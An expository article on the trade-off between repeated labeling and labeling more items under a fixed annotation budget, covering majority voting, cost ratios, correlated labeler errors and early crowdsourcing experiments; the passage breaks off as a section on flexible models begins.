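# Repeated Labeling Versus Labeling More Items Under a Fixed Budget

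## What is being chosen between?

Machine-learning systems that sort images, answer questions or flag abusive posts usually learn from examples that people have judged, and developers usually test them on more such examples. The people who judge the examples are called labelers or annotators. Some are specialists, and many are crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. All of them make mistakes, and each judgment costs money, so anyone who commissions a dataset has to decide how many people should label each example.

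Suppose a team can pay for 3,000 judgments of whether a photograph contains a storefront. It can show 3,000 photographs to one person each, or show 1,000 photographs to three people each and keep the majority answer. Asking three people reduces mistakes that would go unnoticed with one, but it leaves 2,000 photographs unlabeled. Real projects face the same choice. With a fixed budget of 12,000 judgments, *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared labeling 12,000 text examples once each with labeling 4,000 examples three times each.

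An item is one thing for people to judge, such as a photograph, a sentence or a pair of chatbot answers, and n is the number of items. A label is one labeler's judgment of one item. Redundancy, k, is the number of labels per item. Single labeling means k = 1, and repeated labeling means k > 1. Labeler accuracy, p, is the probability that a label is correct, where a correct answer exists.

### The budget

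The storefront example treats photographs as free, which they may not be. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, point out that someone may have to go and take the pictures, sometimes at substantial cost. Their other example is a system that recognizes when two web pages describe the same product. There, someone must pull the product details off both pages before anyone can give a verdict. The total cost of a dataset is therefore

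$$B = n\,(C_{\text{item}} + k\,C_{\text{label}}),$$

where $C_{\text{item}}$ is the cost of obtaining one unlabeled item and $C_{\text{label}}$ is the cost of one label. Dividing by the price of a label gives a simpler form:

$$\frac{B}{C_{\text{label}}} = n\,(c + k), \qquad c = \frac{C_{\text{item}}}{C_{\text{label}}}.$$

The number c is the cost ratio. It sets how many items a team gives up when it moves from one label per item to three. Here is the same budget, worth 3,000 labels, at several cost ratios:

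| Cost ratio c | Items at k = 1 | Items at k = 3 | Items given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 750 | 50% |
| 3 | 750 | 500 | 33% |
| 10 | 272 | 230 | 15% |

Under a fixed budget, collecting three labels per item instead of one shrinks the dataset by two thirds if the items are free. If an item costs ten times as much as a label, the dataset shrinks by only about a seventh, because most of the money goes on items either way.

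Cheap labels raise c just as expensive items do. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models from human judgments, puts one human verdict on a pair of chatbot answers at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars. A verdict from a language model costs less than a cent. At a dollar a label, an item that costs ten cents to prepare has a cost ratio of 0.1. Hand the labeling to a model and the same item has a ratio above 10. (The formula also assumes that every item costs the same and every label costs the same, which is a simplification.)

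### Majority voting

Having paid for several labels on an item, a team needs some way to merge them. The simplest is a majority vote, whose mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on collective decisions in 1785. Take a question with two possible answers and an odd k, so that ties cannot happen. If each label is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is correct is

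$$M_k(p) = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j}\,(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

Here j is the number of correct labels. The sum runs over every j that makes a majority, and the binomial coefficient $\binom{k}{j}$ counts the ways exactly j of the k labelers can be right.

The majority of three labelers is right if all three are right, with probability $p^3$, or if exactly two are, with probability $3p^2(1-p)$. At a labeler accuracy of $p = 0.7$, these probabilities are 0.343 and 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. For labeler accuracies of 0.6 and 0.9, the majority's accuracy is 0.648 and 0.972, respectively.

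With a budget of 3,000 labels and free photographs, single labeling at p = 0.7 gives the team about 2,100 correct labels and 900 wrong ones, with no way to tell which are wrong. Three labels per photograph give about 784 correct majority answers and 216 wrong ones. At p = 0.9, single labeling gives about 2,700 correct and 300 wrong, while three labels per photograph give about 972 correct and 28 wrong. The better dataset isn't obvious from these counts and depends largely on what the team wants the labels for.

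The formula also needs several things to be true of the labelers, and in practice they often aren't.

Condorcet's result assumes that errors are independent, a premise that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), who study the result's use in theories of democracy, call "notoriously violated". Labelers read the same instructions and fall for the same misleading cues. If three of them always made the same mistakes, their majority would be as accurate as any one of them, and the team would have paid for two useless labels. Partly shared errors reduce the benefit of voting. If the three labelers are either all right or all wrong on half the items and err independently on the other half, then at p = 0.7 the majority is right 74.2% of the time, compared with 78.4% when all errors are independent. Sheng and colleagues expected real labelers to make correlated errors, but their experiments used simulated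 labelers whose errors were independent by construction.

Majority voting improves accuracy only if p exceeds one half. At exactly 0.5, the majority is right half the time, the same as a single label. Below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy. Three labelers with an accuracy of 0.4 produce a majority that is right with probability 0.352, and that probability falls toward zero as k grows.

Even a competent workforce can be this bad on particular items. The formula uses the same p for every item, but accuracy can vary between items. Suppose labelers are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is still 0.7, but three votes per item raise it to only 0.760, rather than the 0.784 the formula gives. Even a hundred votes per item could not raise it much above 0.75, because extra votes make the majority more likely to be wrong on the hard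 quarter. Such items do occur. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a labeler may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong, and if most labelers do so, asking more of them won't help.

The most basic assumption is that a correct answer exists. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call this the main metaphysical assumption behind results of this kind. It is mostly harmless for storefronts but doubtful for much of what people now pay labelers to judge.

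### Noise and ambiguity

Two labelers can disagree because of label noise, where one of them misses the correct answer through error or inattention. They can also disagree because the item is ambiguous, which means it has no single right answer and even careful people judge it differently. Researchers on language data often call legitimate disagreement human label variation, a term Barbara Plank introduced in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022).

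Both kinds occur in natural language inference, a task in which a labeler reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of noise. The item's first sentence says that some people in Asia made little effort to convert the locals, despite the Jesuit presence there. The second says that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. Four labelers chose contradiction, and one of them also chose entailment, explaining that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand", which fits neither sentence. At least a month later, all four reviewed every label and explanation without names attached and rejected the entailment label, including the person who had given it. *VariErr NLI* counts a label as an error when nobody who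 gave it still stands by their own explanation.

For ambiguity, take a pair that Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reproduce from an earlier dataset with 100 labels per item. The first sentence is "Technological advances generally come in waves that crest and eventually subside"; the second is "Advances in electronics come in waves". Of the 100 labelers, 82 chose entailment, 17 neutral and 1 contradiction. Someone who takes electronics to be covered by the general statement will pick entailment. Someone who notices that what holds of technology in general need not hold of electronics will pick neutral. It's hard to call either of them careless. (The lone vote for contradiction may well be a slip, though the count alone can't settle that.)

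Vote counts are generally a poor guide to whether labelers disagree because they make mistakes or because the items are ambiguous. If labelers have an accuracy of 0.7 and each item gets three labels, the chance of a two-to-one split is 3p(1−p), or 63%, even when every item has a clear right answer. If the items are instead ambiguous and 70% of careful people favor one reading, the chance of a split is also 63%, and the two datasets look the same. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) includes a model of the ambiguous case, in which fully reliable labelers give item i a positive label with probability $\theta_i$ because the item itself is ambiguous. The voting arithmetic is the same, but 0.784 is now the probability that a majority of three labelers favors the more popular reading, rather than the probability that the majority is correct. Collecting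 more votes doesn't establish whether the more popular reading is correct.

### What the labels are for

Teams buy labels for different purposes, and the number of labels per item that suits one purpose may be wrong for another.

- It may want a correct record of each item, as when a library catalogs its photographs. The list of items is then often fixed in advance, and an item without a label is simply a gap. The team succeeds to the extent that each final answer is right.
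- It may want to train a model. Nobody needs to consult the individual labels afterwards, so an error matters only if it makes the model worse. Sheng and colleagues accordingly measure the quality of the labels and the accuracy of the resulting model separately. A model that learns from many similar items may partly average out their errors, which is a kind of voting across items and not within them.
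- It may want to measure one model's accuracy on a test set. Errors in the labels distort the score itself. If each test label on a yes-or-no question is correct with probability 0.7, a flawless model will agree with only about 70% of them, and a bigger test set will just estimate that misleading figure more precisely.
- It may want to rank several models. Here the score of each model can be wrong so long as the order is right. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, treat this as a problem of its own: given a fixed budget of noisy labels, identify the better of two classifiers. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) has a related aim, which is to estimate how many items and how many labels per item a team needs for a measured difference between two models to be reproducible.
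- It may want to describe how opinion divides. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), for instance, concerns predictions of how a whole panel of labelers will split. One label per item can reveal the average split across a large dataset, but it reveals nothing about the split on any particular item. Three labels with two possible answers allow only the shares 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which is too coarse to tell an 82% majority from a 60% one.

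One dataset often has to serve more than one of these purposes, and a team can't always know in advance which will matter most.

### Preference pairs and reward models

The same choice arises in training chatbots, where the item to be labeled is a preference pair, which consists of two model answers to one prompt. The labeler picks the better answer. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need not be correct, because the labeler compares it only with the other one.

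A reward model learns from many preference pairs to give any answer a numerical score, with preferred answers scoring higher than rejected ones. Developers then use these scores to train another model, typically the chatbot.

Here the item is the pair of answers and the label is the labeler's pick. Generating two answers takes only computing time, so with human labelers the cost ratio is probably close to zero in most projects. So 3,000 labels can again cover 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Either option costs at least about $3,000 at Lambert's prices.

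Labeler accuracy is much harder to define for such an item than for the storefronts. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the prompt asks for recipes for five blue cocktails. One answer starts with the ingredients, and the other with a remark about how fun blue cocktails are. Two labelers disagreed about which was better, and it's hard to see what would make either labeler wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, describe three conditions under which disagreement over chatbot answers is mostly random error, so that combining labels recovers what people prefer. Labelers must share an understanding of what they are judging, hold reasonably stable views about it, and use an interface that records those views without distortion. Many comparisons plausibly meet these conditions, especially when one answer is clearly better. But a labeler asked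 for the more "helpful" answer may take the word to mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable. If three labelers each read it differently, they have in effect answered different questions, and their majority vote has no obvious interpretation.

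## How much is another label on the same item worth?

The storefront team has a budget of 3,000 labels and its photographs are free, so it can have a larger dataset with more errors or a smaller, cleaner one. If the team wants to train a model, it needs to know which dataset more clearly shows the patterns the model should learn.

Suppose one such pattern is that storefronts tend to have awnings. A storefront appears in 60% of the photographs with an awning and 40% of those without one, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. Labelers who are right 70% of the time will report a storefront in 54% of the awning photographs (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) and 46% of the others, so the gap in their labels is only 8 points. The majority vote of three such labelers is right 78.4% of the time, which gives a gap of 11.4 points.

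The gap also has to be large relative to its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the photographs have awnings, the 8-point gap from 3,000 single labels is about 4.4 times its standard error. The 11.4-point gap from 1,000 majority answers is only about 3.6 times its standard error, because fluctuations are larger with fewer photographs. The single labels therefore give the team stronger evidence of the pattern, even though 30% of them are wrong.

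### A unit of evidence

The same arithmetic works for any pattern of this kind. If "storefront" is coded as +1 and "no storefront" as −1, a wrong label has the opposite sign from the truth. A label that is correct with probability p therefore averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times the true value. At p = 0.7 that factor is 0.4, which is why 20 points became 8.

Add up n labels, and the signal grows in proportion to n(2p − 1), while chance variation grows in proportion to √n. The ratio between them is √n(2p − 1). Squaring it gives a quantity that rises in step with the number of labels, and so with the money spent:

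$$E = n\,(2p-1)^2.$$

An error-free label contributes one unit, so E is roughly the number of error-free labels that would be equally informative. A label with an accuracy of 0.9 is worth 0.64 units, one with an accuracy of 0.7 is worth 0.16, and one with an accuracy of 0.55 is worth 0.01. For a dataset of majority answers, the accuracy of the majority, $M_k(p)$, takes the place of p. The storefront team then has

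$$3{,}000 \times 0.4^2 = 480 \quad\text{units from single labeling},$$

$$1{,}000 \times 0.568^2 \approx 323 \quad\text{units from three votes per photograph}.$$

Because of the square, small gains in accuracy matter a lot. A labeler who is right 80% of the time produces 0.36 units per label, 2.25 times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. If photographs are free, the team should be willing to pay the better labeler up to 2.25 times as much. One label from the better labeler is also worth slightly more than the majority vote of three labelers who are each right 70% of the time, since that vote is right only 78.4% of the time.

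### Why three votes lose when items are free

Single labeling wins at every accuracy between one half and one, not just at 0.7. For three votes, the signal factors neatly:

$$2M_3(p) - 1 = (2p-1)\,\bigl(1 + 2p(1-p)\bigr).$$

Voting therefore multiplies the signal by g = 1 + 2p(1 − p), and the evidence per item by g². The product p(1 − p) is never more than one quarter, so g is never more than 1.5 and g² never more than 2.25. The team pays for three labels and gets at most 2.25 labels' worth of evidence. (Put in terms of the signal, voting would have to multiply it by √3, about 1.73, to pay for itself.)

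Dorner and Hardt prove that k votes also multiply the signal by less than √k for every larger odd k. Even numbers are no better, since a fourth label can only confirm the majority of the first three or turn it into a tie. Stopping as soon as two labelers agree saves money without changing the majority answer, but at p = 0.7 it raises the total only to about 400 units, still short of 480.

The loss from voting depends on how accurate the labelers are. At p = 0.9, single labeling gives 1,920 units and voting with three labels per item gives 891, a loss of more than half the evidence. Accurate labelers mostly agree, so the second and third labels rarely change the result. As p approaches one half, the loss from three votes shrinks to 25%. Part of this remaining loss occurs because voting records a unanimous verdict and a two-to-one split as the same answer. Training on all the labels without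 voting avoids that part.

### The same factor in learning theory

The square predates crowdsourcing. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a learner that has to pick the right yes-or-no rule out of N candidates. Each example's label is wrong with a fixed probability below one half, independently of the example and of the other errors. Because even the right rule will contradict some labels, the learner can't discard every rule that contradicts one, as it could if there were no errors. Instead, it picks the rule that contradicts the fewest labels.

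The right rule contradicts a label only when the label is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p. A rule that gives the wrong answer on a share ε of examples contradicts labels with probability (1 − p) + ε(2p − 1). The difference between the two rates is ε(2p − 1), compared with ε if every label were correct. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, emphasizes that random errors of this kind preserve the expected order of the rules. But because the difference is smaller, the learner needs more examples to identify the best rule.

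How many more follows from a standard limit on chance deviations. To keep the probability of picking a rule with an error above ε below δ, it is enough to have

$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2\,(2p-1)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples with one label each. Papers on the subject usually write the factor as 1/(1 − 2η)², where η = 1 − p is the error rate; it is the same quantity.

In Angluin and Laird's example, a customs official learns to recognize smugglers from travelers whose luggage has been fully inspected. The official wants a rule that is right at least 80% of the time, and wants to be 98% sure of finding one. If there are 1,000 candidate rules and inspections are right 90% of the time, the formula gives a sample of about 900 travelers. At 70% accuracy, it gives about 3,600. Inspecting each traveler three times at 70% accuracy and taking the majority verdict would cut the number of travelers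 to about 1,780 but take about 5,350 inspections.

These amounts are sufficient, and a better learner might need fewer labels, but no learner can avoid the squared dependence on 2p − 1. Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, showed that the information one noisy label carries about the right rule is at most proportional to (2p − 1)² when the error rate is bounded away from zero. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a lower bound with the same factor for quantum learners. The bound also applies to ordinary learners, because a quantum learner can measure its data and then do what an ordinary learner would.

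Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, compare single labeling with collecting enough votes per item to remove practically all errors. The number of labels needed for voting also grows with 1/(2p − 1)², but the total is slightly higher because the votes per item must increase with the number of items to keep every majority correct. By their bound, 133 labels per photograph are enough to be 95% sure that all 1,000 majority answers are correct at p = 0.7. A sharper calculation would give a smaller number, but the total would still exceed the team's budget of 3,000 labels.

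### Where the measure breaks down

The squared signal is only a first-order measure of evidence about patterns that run across many items. For a team that needs a correct catalog entry for every photograph, 480 units are of little use if 30% of the entries are wrong.

The squared signal is also less reliable when labels are very accurate. Dorner and Hardt derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value, which they use to bound the chance that the worse of two classifiers scores higher on a test set. The bound is nearly exact when labels are close to coin flips but grows loose as labels improve. Comparing two loose bounds can mislead, so they needed sharper mathematics for their theorem on ranking classifiers. Gentile and Helmbold found that, for some natural families of rules, the number of examples needed grows faster with noisy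 labels than with perfect ones as the target error shrinks. A perfectly clean dataset can therefore be worth somewhat more than the squared signal implies.

The bigger omission from n(2p − 1)² is probably the model that learns from the labels, since a very flexible model can fit wrong labels as readily as right ones. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, studied this using a bound that Aslam and Decatur proved in 1998. The bound contains the squared factor and the VC dimension, which measures a type of model's flexibility by the size of the largest set of items it can label in every possible way. Lin et al. fixed a budget of 1,000 labels, put the accuracy of majority votes into the bound, and searched for the number of items that minimized the guaranteed error.

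The best number of labels per item rose with model flexibility. Even at p = 0.9, where the squared signal least favors voting, single labeling gave the lowest bound for simple models and repeated labeling gave the lowest bound for flexible ones. Lin and colleagues caution that the choice with the lowest bound need not have the lowest actual error. Bounds like this one can be very far from how models perform in practice, so 480 against 323 is best treated as a starting estimate.

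### When items cost money

All the comparisons so far assumed free photographs. At a cost ratio of c, a budget worth B labels buys B/(c + 1) items with one label each, or B/(c + 3) items with three. Each item with three votes carries g² times as much evidence, so the two strategies tie when g²/(c + 3) = 1/(c + 1). Solving for c gives the break-even cost ratio:

$$c = \frac{3 - g^2}{g^2 - 1}, \qquad g = 1 + 2p(1-p).$$

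Three votes per item give more evidence than single labeling when the cost of an item, divided by the cost of a label, is above a break-even ratio. That ratio is about 0.97 when labeler accuracy p is 0.7, 1.7 at p = 0.8, 4.1 at p = 0.9 and 9.0 at p = 0.95. It falls toward 0.6 as p nears one half, but never below it. By this measure, a team whose items cost less than 0.6 times as much as a label always gets more evidence from single labeling than from three votes, however poor its labelers are.

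More than three votes can pay when items are expensive. With a budget worth 3,000 labels and p = 0.7, the units of evidence are:

| Cost ratio c | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 480 | 323 | 272 | 215 |
| 1 | 240 | 242 | 227 | 193 |
| 3 | 120 | 161 | 170 | 161 |
| 10 | 44 | 74 | 91 | 102 |

When a new item costs as much as one label (c = 1), it makes little difference whether each item gets one label or three. At c = 10, one label per item gives less than half as much evidence for the same budget as nine labels per item, because each new item costs as much as ten labels before anyone labels it.

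Dorner and Hardt also list costly unlabeled data among the exceptions to their advice to label each item once. The product-matching task from Sheng and colleagues could be such a case. If extracting the details from two web pages takes five times as long as judging whether they match, c is 5, and three votes per item are better than one for labelers who are right up to about 90% of the time. Human verdicts on chatbot answers, by contrast, have a low cost ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, single labeling is better at any labeler accuracy.

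### Averages of numerical ratings

Labels can also be numbers, such as a score from 1 to 10 for how helpful an answer is, and the team may want an average score over all the prompts that users might send. There is no accuracy p here. What matters is how much the scores vary, and there are two sources of variation. Some answers really are better than others, and the spread of their typical scores is the between-item variance, $\sigma_b^2$. Labelers also give different scores to the same answer, and that spread is the within-item variance, $\sigma_w^2$. With n randomly chosen items and k independent ratings of each, the variance of the overall average is

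$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}.$$

Extra ratings of the same items reduce only the second term. If items are free, the budget fixes the total number of ratings nk, so raising k leaves the second term unchanged and makes the first one larger. One rating per item is then best, no matter how much labelers disagree.

If items cost something, n is B/(c + k), and the variance is proportional to

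$$(c+k)\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{k}\right) = c\,\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2 + k\,\sigma_b^2 + \frac{c\,\sigma_w^2}{k}.$$

Only the last two terms depend on k, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The best number of ratings per item is therefore

$$k = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}},$$

or 1 if the formula gives less than 1.

If the between-item variance is 1, the within-item variance is 4, and an item costs four times as much as a rating, the best number of ratings per item, k, is √(4 × 4) = 4. A budget worth 2,400 ratings then covers 300 items, and the average has a standard error of 0.082. One rating each on 480 items gives 0.102, and ten ratings each on 171 items give 0.090. Three or five ratings per item would raise the standard error by only about 1% compared with four, so the exact number isn't critical. If an item cost a tenth as much as a rating, the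 formula would give 0.63, so one rating per item would be best.

Survey statisticians call this setup two-stage sampling. An interviewer who questions several households in each village faces the same trade-off, with travel to a village as the item cost. Generalizability theory, the branch of psychometrics that separates the sources of variation in test scores, splits the variance in a similar way.

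Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive the rule for a newer problem, estimating how well a language model performs under a reward model. Their items are prompts, and the model's answers take the place of labels. Processing a new prompt takes extra compute, which generating another answer to the same prompt avoids. They point out that even knowing the average score on each prompt exactly cannot make up for having too few prompts. They also give a cruder rule for unknown variances, which sets the best k to c to the power 2/3. At c = 8 it gives 4 answers per prompt, while the square-root rule with equal variances gives about 3.

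Both rules assume that the items are a sample from a larger set. If the team cares only about the 300 answers it already has, it can rate all of them, so the between-item term disappears and the only way to improve the average is to collect more ratings of the same answers.

### When labelers share errors

The calculations above also assume that labelers err independently, and they usually don't. Let r be the correlation between two labelers' errors on the same item: 0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if the labelers always make the same ones. The average of k such errors has a variance (1 + (k − 1)r)/k times that of a single error. With independent errors the multiplier would be 1/k, so k correlated labels are worth only

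$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. Five labels with r = 0.5 count as 5/3, or about 1.67.

| Error correlation r | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.57 | 5.26 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is 1/r independent labels, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand labels on one photograph are worth less than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages and only approximate for majority votes, but correlation reduces the value of both by a similar amount. When three labelers are all right or all wrong together on half the items, as in the earlier example, r is 0.5. With the storefront budget, voting then gives 234 units instead of 323, and the break-even cost ratio rises from 0.97 to about 3.3.

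This can happen even when labelers don't influence one another, because some items are harder than others. The labelers in the earlier example who do worse than chance on a hard quarter of the items have an error correlation of about 0.14, even if they work separately and never make the same mistake for the same reason. Three votes from them give about 270 units.

Asking the same person again is probably worse than asking someone else. Heinecke and Reyzin assume that a worker who sees an item a second time will always repeat the first answer, which makes r equal to 1. Real people are less consistent, but their second answer is still far from independent of the first. Errors in repeated verdicts from a language model may also be correlated. These verdicts are so cheap that c can exceed 10, where the best choice in the table of budgets is about nine votes. But if nine verdicts from one model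 have an error correlation of 0.5, they are worth only 1.8 independent verdicts.

If the same five people give every item a numerical rating and two of them are lenient, the overall average will be too high, and rating more items won't bring it down. The team needs more raters, or raters whose leniency it can measure and correct for.

More votes can't remove an error that all labelers share. If every labeler mistakes a painted mural of a shop for a storefront, the majority label will be wrong however many votes are collected. Labeling more photographs doesn't help either, because the model will learn to classify murals as storefronts. Angluin and Laird's result, that a learner can cope with any error rate below one half, holds only for random errors. They contrast random errors with a model in which an adversary corrupts a share of the examples in the most damaging way. Kearns and Li had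 shown in 1987 that, for a wide range of problems, no learner can guarantee an error as low as 5% once such an adversary controls 5% of the examples. Labelers' shared mistakes are usually less harmful than an adversary's. But a team that suspects such mistakes will do better to rewrite its instructions, or to find labelers who can recognize murals, than to buy more labels for the same items or for new ones.

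## What did the first crowdsourcing experiments find?

People who label data were weighing quality against quantity before crowdsourcing became common. *quality vs quantity in data annotation*, a 2007 blog post about language processing, considered a labeler with a fixed amount of time who can label more items by taking less care over each. The post used the factor 2p − 1 from learning theory, which shrinks toward zero as carelessness lowers p toward one half. If a careful labeler is right 90% of the time and could work twice as fast by rushing, then by the squared-signal measure, 100 careful labels are worth 64 error-free ones. The 200 rushed labels are worth more than that if over 78% are correct.

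Mechanical Turk gave researchers another way to improve accuracy. They could pay several workers a fraction of a cent each to answer the same question.

### Matching an expert

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, tested the quality of crowd workers' labels. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks, 21,690 labels in all, for $25.82. In the task they studied most closely, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. Six experts had already rated the same headlines, so the researchers could test how many workers' ratings they had to average to agree with the experts as well as another expert did.

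On average, it took four workers to match one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine. For fear, even ten workers fell slightly short of one expert. Workers also did well on questions with a right answer. When they chose the sense of "president" used in a passage, their majority differed from the official answer on only one of 177 passages. On that passage, nine of the ten workers voted against the official answer, which mistakenly listed the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

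Snow and colleagues also trained a simple model on the 100 headlines and tested it on 900 others. Although it took four workers to equal one expert, one worker's rating per headline was usually enough to train the model. For five of the seven ratings, a model trained on single worker ratings beat a model trained on one expert's. The researchers suggest that an expert's personal leanings affect the ratings of all 100 headlines, whereas a set of single ratings comes from several workers, whose leanings partly cancel.

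Averaging ten workers' ratings gave an even better model. Its predictions correlated at 0.19 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.14 for single ratings, though both correlations are weak. But the ten-worker model used ten times as many labels on the same 100 headlines. The experiment didn't test whether labeling 1,000 headlines once each would have been better.

### Decision trees and simulated labelers

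Sheng and colleagues did compare repeated labeling with labeling more items, in the same year, using simulated labelers. They took 12 existing datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. In each run they set aside 30% of the items for testing and hid the labels of the rest. Whenever a strategy requested a label, their program returned the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. They then trained a decision tree, a model that sorts items by one feature after another, such as a mushroom's smell and then its spore color, and gives an answer at the end of each branch. They repeated each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

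In one experiment on classifying mushrooms, unlabeled examples were free and labelers were right 60% of the time. Two strategies each started with the same number of examples, 100, with one label per example. One strategy added every further label to its original 100 examples, while the other used each to label a new example. Over a range of about 5,000 labels, relabeling the original 100 produced more accurate decision trees.

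With 50 mushrooms and labelers who were right 80% of the time, however, labeling new mushrooms worked better than relabeling the same ones. Repeated labeling soon made nearly all 50 answers correct, and further labels then made no difference because 50 mushrooms were too few to learn the whole pattern from.

Sheng and colleagues explain both results by the slope of the learning curve, a graph of a model's accuracy against the number of items in its training set. Each level of label accuracy has its own curve, which is higher for cleaner labels. Labeling a new item moves a team to the right along its current curve, while buying another label for an old item moves it up toward the curve for cleaner labels. With 50 mushrooms and fairly good labels, the curve is still steep, so new items help a lot. With 100 mushrooms and very noisy labels, the curve climbs slowly and lies far below the one for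 clean labels, so better labels help more.

They also ran experiments in which items cost money. At a cost ratio of 3, a singly labeled item costs as much as four labels and an item with five labels costs as much as eight, so repeated labeling got only half as many items. At p = 0.6 it still beat single labeling on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the last. (Choosing which items to relabel did better than relabeling everything equally.)

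Two of the same researchers had concerns about these results, and those concerns led to a larger version of the study, *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010). The paper became a journal article in 2014.

Accuracy can mislead when nearly all answers are the same. In a dataset of patients with thyroid disease, 94% of the answers are "no", so a model that always says no is 94% accurate. The new study therefore measured how often a model scores a random "yes" item above a random "no" item, which is 50% for a model that has learned nothing. On some of the original datasets, even trees trained on clean labels did poorly by this measure, so one strategy had little room to beat another. Ipeirotis and colleagues kept the eight datasets on which the trees did well and ran each experiment 50 times.

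Most of the conclusions stayed the same, and one new experiment strengthened the case for repeated labeling. In the 2008 experiments with free items, repeated labeling could only add labels to its original mushrooms. In the new experiment, it could add new mushrooms with ten labels each, while single labeling added ten mushrooms with one label each for the same price. At p = 0.6, putting ten labels on one mushroom still produced better decision trees than labeling ten mushrooms once.

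That is surprising, because by the squared-signal measure single labeling should win whenever items are free. Here are the units of evidence that a budget worth 5,000 labels buys in each of these experiments, beside the strategy that gave the better trees:

| Experiment | Single labeling | Repeated labeling | Better trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free items, p = 0.6, same 100 items relabeled | 200 | 72 | Repeated |
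| Free items, p = 0.8, same 50 items relabeled | 1,800 | 50 | Single |
| Free items, p = 0.6, 10 labels per item | 200 | 109 | Repeated |
| c = 3, p = 0.6, 5 labels per item | 50 | 83 | Repeated |
| c = 10, p = 0.6, 12 labels per item | 18 | 58 | Repeated |

The measure is wrong about which strategy is better in both experiments with free items and p = 0.6. It assumes that a model pools evidence from many items, so that labeling errors cancel out, but a decision tree does this only partly. Each question in the tree splits the items into smaller groups, and in a group of three or four mushrooms, wrong labels can easily outnumber right ones.

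A model that gives each new item the label of the most similar item in its training set shows the problem in an extreme form. If labels are right 70% of the time, this model will be wrong about 30% of the time however many singly labeled items it has, because it copies one label instead of averaging several. Three votes per item would reduce its error to about 22%. The trees in these experiments have some of the same weakness, but it is less extreme because the software prunes branches that rest on little evidence.

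### A test with paid transcribers

In a 2010 experiment with real workers, single labeling worked better. For *Cheap, Fast and Good Enough*, Novotney and Callison-Burch paid Mechanical Turk workers to transcribe telephone conversations and used the transcripts to train a speech recognizer. The recordings already existed, so items were effectively free. A budget for 60 hours of transcription could cover 60 hours of speech once or 20 hours three times.

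In one speech recognition experiment, three workers transcribed each snippet of speech, and the researchers used a professional transcript to pick the best of the three versions. This gave repeated transcription an advantage that no ordinary project would have, and it cut the disagreement with the professionals from 24% to 13%. Even so, the recognizer trained on 20 hours of these selected transcripts had a word error rate of 40.9%, compared with 37.6% for the one trained on 60 hours transcribed once. Training on 20 hours of professional transcripts gave 39.5%, so even nearly perfect labels could not make up for having a third as much speech.

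Single labeling probably works better for a speech recognizer than for a decision tree. The same sounds and common words recur throughout the recordings, so one worker's mistake has little effect on what the recognizer learns. The disagreement figures also overstate the harm from mistakes, since they count spelling differences such as "geez" versus "jeez" as errors.

Novotney and Callison-Burch also found that paying less didn't make the work noticeably worse. When they cut the price of a batch of ten snippets from 20 cents to 5, disagreement with the professionals rose from 17% to 18%. A few workers complained about the pay.

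### Flexible models gain more from repetition

Lin and colleagues took up the question in 2014, after simulating labelers with an accuracy of 0.55 on 12 real datasets. Repeated labeling had helped on five of the datasets for no obvious reason, so they examined the type of model, the accuracy of the labelers and the size of the budget.

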